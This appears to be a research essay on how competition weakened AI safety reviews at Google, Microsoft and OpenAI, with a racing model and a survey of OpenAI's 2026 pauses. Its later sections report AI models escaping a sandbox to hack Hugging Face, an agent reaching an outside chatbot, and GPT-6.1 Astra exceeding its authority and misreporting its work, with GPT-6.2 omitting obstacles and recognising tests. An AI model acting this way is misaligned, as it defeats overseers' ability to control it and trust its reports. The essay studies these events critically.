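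*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Most interviewees had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus.

Staff told researchers that product teams were usually friendly but would not delay a launch. Teams often came to the staff after training a model, when it was too late to change much. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a product. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked whether the target was 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no clear answer. Gennai mentioned the same two numbers, which makes it easier to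 believe that she was guessing.

The interviewees also described constant reorganisations, and one intern had three bosses in three months. The team's move in Microsoft's October 2022 reorganisation is therefore weak evidence of unusual haste by itself, and John Montgomery's recorded explanation matters much more.

These findings give qualified support to the view that reviews were weak before ChatGPT. Ali and colleagues told participants of their interest in "organizational barriers and challenges", so they were likely to hear about barriers. One of the four researchers worked at Google. The team changed the companies' names to protect participants, so readers can't tell how many participants worked at Google or Microsoft. Fieldwork began in 2022 and the paper came out in June 2023, so most of the interviews probably took place before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

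*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28. The review reports that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. The change it describes is more gradual and mixed than a collapse after November 2022.

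Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, which gave them good access and perhaps some reason to notice progress. The research they had to work with is a larger problem, since only two of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment and about 80 per cent included participants from the United States. Many interviews can show that a complaint is common, but not how much a particular event changed the power of a reviewer at Google.

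### How good the evidence is

The evidence about the launches comes in several forms, and some are much better for judging motives than others.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Montgomery's meeting with Ethics and Society | Preserves what he said at the time | One manager's view of his superiors' motives |
| Email that reporters saw | Sam Schillace on being first | Preserves the exact wording | Doesn't show that anyone acted on it |
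| Document that sources described | The March evaluation of Bard | Points to a specific objection | Outsiders can't compare the two versions |
| Sworn testimony | Rosie Campbell on the Indian test | Lawyers can question the witness, who risks a penalty for lying | The witness may not have seen the events |
| Recollection | Amodei on holding back Claude | Can reveal reasons that nobody wrote down | Memory and self-interest can change the story |
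| Company statement | Frank Shaw on the Indian test | Strong when it embarrasses the company | Weak when it offers general reassurance |

A recording is usually the best of these kinds of evidence, but its value depends on how directly the speaker knows the subject. Montgomery was explaining a decision he was carrying out himself, while Gennai was passing on what Walker had said. Testimony has a similar limit. Campbell worked at OpenAI, but the Indian test took place in a Microsoft product, so Shaw's reluctant correction is probably better evidence than Campbell's sworn testimony that the test skipped the Deployment Safety Board.

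Montgomery's recording is the best evidence that pressure to ship weakened an ethics team, but it probably predates ChatGPT. The case that ChatGPT itself changed the reviews therefore depends more on Google, where reporters relied on internal slides, employees' memories and Gennai's account of Walker's meeting. Those sources agree well enough on the timing that ChatGPT probably had an effect, but they are less reliable on how much the reviews weakened.

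The press reports may draw on fewer people than their combined interview total. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of the two companies, and Bloomberg spoke to 18 at Google. Wired interviewed more than 50 at Google, according to Quartz. That makes at least 83 interviews, but someone willing to talk to one reporter may well have talked to another. The overlap could be especially large on the Bard evaluation, since Gennai's group had only about 30 members and few of them would have seen the document.

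Leaks are also biased towards failures. A reviewer whose objection disappears from a report has a much stronger reason to call a journalist than one who persuades a team to fix a product. Of the hundreds of reviews that Google carried out in 2023, the press described one in detail, and nobody outside the company knows how the others ended. The companies' own publications have the opposite bias. Google chose to describe the review that restricted its video-dubbing service, which made the process look strict. A routine review with an unremarkable result is unlikely to appear in either source.

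## Which launch controls held and which gave way

When Jen Gennai suggested in December 2022 that Google could accept a fairness score of 80 or 85 per cent, she said that the child safety score would stay at 100. Competition from ChatGPT had put the same pressure on both thresholds, so it can't alone explain why she was willing to lower only one. In the six cases, most of the controls that survived either took little effort to keep or would have had serious consequences if ignored.

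Several later launches fit this pattern, but OpenAI's decision to scrap a model in September 2026 fits less well, because the company was competing fiercely with Anthropic at the time and no published account mentions a regulator asking it to wait.

### The controls compared

In the table, "on paper" means the evidence shows only what the rule was or might become, not how the company applied it. A turn cap limits the length of a conversation.

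| Control | Who could override it | What ignoring it cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's child safety threshold | Google's executives | Probably lawsuits and a scandal | Held, on paper |
| Google's fairness threshold | Google's executives | Probably complaints about bias | Lowered, on paper |
| Reviewers' recommendation on Bard | Gennai and senior executives | Nothing until the press found out | Bypassed, according to two people |
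| Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | Unclear, but the Bing team went ahead without it | Nothing until 2024 | Bypassed in India |
| Ethics and Society team | Microsoft's product managers and executives | Staff complaints and some bad press | Cut, then eliminated |
| Staged access | Each company's executives | More people exposed to early faults | Held at launch, then loosened |
| Turn caps | Each company's executives | More conversations that went wrong | Held at Google's launch; Microsoft added one late, then raised it |
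| Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) | Nobody at Google, though courts could review its orders | A possible ban or fine | Held for about four weeks |

Google has not published Bard's readiness scores, so people outside the company would not know if the chatbot had launched with a child safety score of 97. Google may never have used the lower fairness threshold.

Executives' power to override a control explains only part of the table. They had no power over the DPC's questions, and they waited for the DPC. But they could have lowered the child safety threshold too, and apparently they didn't. A chatbot that harmed a child could bring lawsuits and public anger, and calling it an experiment would do little to calm the parents, while a biased answer was more likely to bring bad press.

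Staged access and turn caps lasted because they had few drawbacks for the companies. A waiting list also spreads the load on a company's servers, and most Bing users found their answers within Microsoft's five-turn limit. Microsoft raised the limit when some users asked for longer conversations.

A DSB review of GPT-4 before the Indian test would have taken time, and Microsoft faced no consequences for skipping it while outsiders didn't know it was required. Daniel Kokotajlo described the skipped review to a reporter in 2024, when the test was long over and Bing's chatbot was an established product. The recommendation against Bard also became public only after the launch.

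### The cost of delay, before and after a rival launches

A company that cares only about money will spend another month fixing a chatbot before launch if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of the delay. The expected loss avoided is the reduction in the chance of a serious failure multiplied by what that failure would cost the company.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's work would cut the chance of a serious failure from 20 per cent to 10, and that a failure would cost the company $200 million. Waiting the month would then avoid an expected loss of $20 million.

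| Situation | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Cost of a month's delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10% × $200m = $20m | $5m | Wait |
| A rival has launched | 10% × $200m = $20m | $50m | Launch |
| A rival has launched, and the law penalises an early launch | $20m + 40% × $100m = $60m | $50m | Wait |

In the last row, launching early carries a 40 per cent chance of a regulator's order that would cost the company $100 million. Waiting also avoids that expected cost of $40 million.

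The chatbot and the reviewers' findings are the same in all three rows. The reviewers might feel influential in the first row and ignored in the second, although nobody has disputed their evidence. Something like this seems to have happened at Google between November 2022 and March 2023.

A penalty changes the decision only if it is large enough. If a month's delay cost $70 million, the company in the last row would launch despite the penalty.

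The calculation also leaves out any harm that the company doesn't pay for. If a failure would cost users another $400 million, waiting would save them an expected $40 million, but the company in the second row has no financial reason to count that. Much of the $50 million cost of delay may be business that would go to the rival, which is no loss to the public. But users would also go a month without a product they might find useful, so a longer review isn't automatically better for them.

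A rival can also reduce the harm a company expects from its own mistakes, because people who are used to one chatbot making things up may be less shocked when a second does. The "experiment" label probably reduced that harm too. If the label and the public's lower expectations halved the cost of a failure, waiting would avoid only $10 million in losses.

No published account shows anyone at Google or Microsoft making such a calculation, and executives would have had to guess most of the numbers. It can still explain the Indian test, which took place before Microsoft had a popular chatbot, ChatGPT, to compete with. Skipping the DSB carried so little risk of punishment that even a small benefit from starting early could outweigh that risk.

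### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model

The $50 million in the example is fixed, but in a real race the cost of being careful depends on how careful everyone else is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, though for a race to create the first extremely powerful AI, not chatbots.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

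A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so this raises its expected payoff by about ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*.

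The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so more teams or more enmity make disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skipping precautions helps less when ability matters more.

The researchers were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it only needs to move fast enough to discourage the second-strongest. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. When enmity is 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

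| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Google's behaviour resembles the public case. For years it held back LaMDA, apparently without fearing that anyone was close behind. Google then saw from ChatGPT how near OpenAI was, and accepted more risk within weeks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a race to the bottom could lead to the equilibrium, but the 2023 launches show only one step of such a race, taken by Google.

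Several of the race model's assumptions don't fit chatbots well. It assumes one race with one winner, but Microsoft's six-week lead over Google gained it very little in search. It also assumes that a failure is catastrophic for every competitor, whereas a bad chatbot is not, and some of the embarrassment falls on its maker. The model leaves out regulators and precautions that take little effort, such as a turn cap.

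The model is more useful for thinking about agreements. Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust between teams, merging projects or agreeing to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. But no company can easily check what the others are doing. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, wrote when he left the company that problems with making and verifying credible promises about safety "further incentivize corner-cutting" (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

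### Anthropic's condition for pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule much like the model's formula for the leading team. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the new version. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

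A reasonable argument for this is that if a careful company stops while a careless one is close behind, the careless one takes the lead and the public may be no safer. The model partly supports this argument, because only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

But the new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. A promise that applies only when it is easy to keep offers little protection against competitive pressure. Anthropic also has a financial interest in whether its lead is judged significant. The change closely fits the idea that companies weigh safeguards against what they would lose by delaying, and it is stronger evidence than a missed review because the company wrote the exception into its own rules.

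### Gemini's images and OpenAI's shorter tests

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini, the chatbot it had launched as Bard, from generating images of people, about three weeks after adding image generation. Users had asked for historical figures and received, among other things, racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Reviewers had reportedly asked for more time before the launch, but they had feared a different failure. Google had earlier worried that image generators would reproduce demeaning stereotypes.

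Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A safeguard against one kind of bias had caused a different fault. More time would have helped only if someone had thought to ask for a picture of German soldiers in 1943. This weakens the case for longer reviews, and Bing's testers had the same trouble with long conversations. Still, another month of varied testing would have given Google's staff many more chances to find the problem.

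Google's response also fits the pattern in the table. Waiting would have delayed the whole tool, whereas turning off pictures of people after a public scandal removed one feature and limited the damage.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. Meyer puts the time at nine days, though the two reports may have counted different parts of the work.

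A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing was too tight. He had expected the problem, and in April he had agreed a "fallback plan" with Mira Murati and other leaders, under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked if the tests found anything alarming. The team also held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to study them.

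The fallback plan was probably the best part of the arrangement, because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result by releasing another version of the model without moving the launch date. Google had no such option with Bard in March 2023, since it had no earlier chatbot on the market. OpenAI apparently never needed its plan. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The deadline clearly shortened the review, but there is no sign that it changed the result.

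OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept that promise. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test its new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", and some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

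OpenAI replied that safety remained a priority and pointed to automated tests and to tests on nearly finished models. The defence of automation is partly fair, because software can be used to put more questions to a model in an afternoon than a person could in a month. But it is less useful for finding faults nobody has thought of, since people have to decide what to test for. The drop in testing time from months to days is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's growing emphasis on speed than of any increase in the danger of its models.

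### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own work or withheld a model at least four times.

| When OpenAI disclosed it | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its existing tests had missed | Not stated |
| 18 August | Some training of models meant for release | A hacking incident and a new model's possible cyber abilities | Two weeks |
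| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | An AI agent got online and reached an outside chatbot | Until 1 October |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authority or report accurately on its work | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

In the July case, OpenAI did something similar to what Microsoft could have done in India. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use of the model by the company's own staff, which revealed new kinds of failure. OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests.

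Also in July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

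OpenAI said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, the one figure OpenAI gave that outsiders can interpret. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As written, this comes close to a binding gate, because whoever wants to continue must show that the alarm is false.

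The September pause began late in the month and ended on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI took its models offline and gave them a stored copy of web pages instead of waiting until it could trust them online. It had good reason, since its own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. Like Microsoft's turn cap, cutting off internet access reduced the risk without a long delay.

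GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for the pattern. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it was due in October and was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Business customers want this from an AI agent, and Anthropic was competing for them. The replacement arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after the original would have, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. The delay was similar to Bard's in the European Union, except that no regulator had raised questions.

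### Why OpenAI waited

The danger was no longer hypothetical, because Hugging Face had been attacked, the public knew about it, and another model had just got online when it wasn't supposed to. In the invented example, a company that expects a month's work to cut the risk of failure by 30 percentage points instead of 10 avoids $60 million of harm, so it should accept a $50 million delay even without a legal penalty. Employees had warned Google's executives about Bard's diving advice, but there was no known injury.

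OpenAI also had less to lose from waiting than Google did in 2023. Its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September, and two more models, Sol and Luna, which it had released the week before news of the cancellation. Google had no general chatbot to offer the public until it released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT.

Rivals were also slowing down, at least a little. By August the leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. In the racing model, a company can take more precautions if it expects its competitors to do the same. But nobody has published evidence that the letter influenced the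 decision on GPT-6.1.

It is unclear who made that decision. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two respects and wasn't ready for release, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). She may have had the authority to block the release, or she may have been explaining a decision by Sam Altman and other executives. If the executives agreed with her, this case, like Google's years of caution over LaMDA, can't show what would have happened if they had wanted to launch.

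OpenAI's motive is also open to doubt. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Most of the detail about these pauses comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing careful. But her criticism applies less well to GPT-6.1, because scrapping a model costs more than announcing a new policy. A model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to withhold it.

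The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November offers a partial check on how firm the standard was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. According to the GPT-6.2 safety document, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

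That sounds close to the second fault. OpenAI may still have kept to its standard, since the comparison is with GPT-6, not the scrapped version, which could have been much worse. But Bloomberg mentions no score that a model must reach on either fault, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI became more willing to accept the result. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs than GPT-6 of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

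OpenAI kept some of its precautions. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, it said it planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. For GPT-6.2, it gave an outside organisation, SecureBio, early access to check for biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

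With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fault affected a second layer of protection.

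An outside reviewer's objection led to a product change in about a week, 11 days before the launch. SecureBio doesn't report that the fix delayed the release, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted the same objection if the fix had taken long enough to delay the launch.
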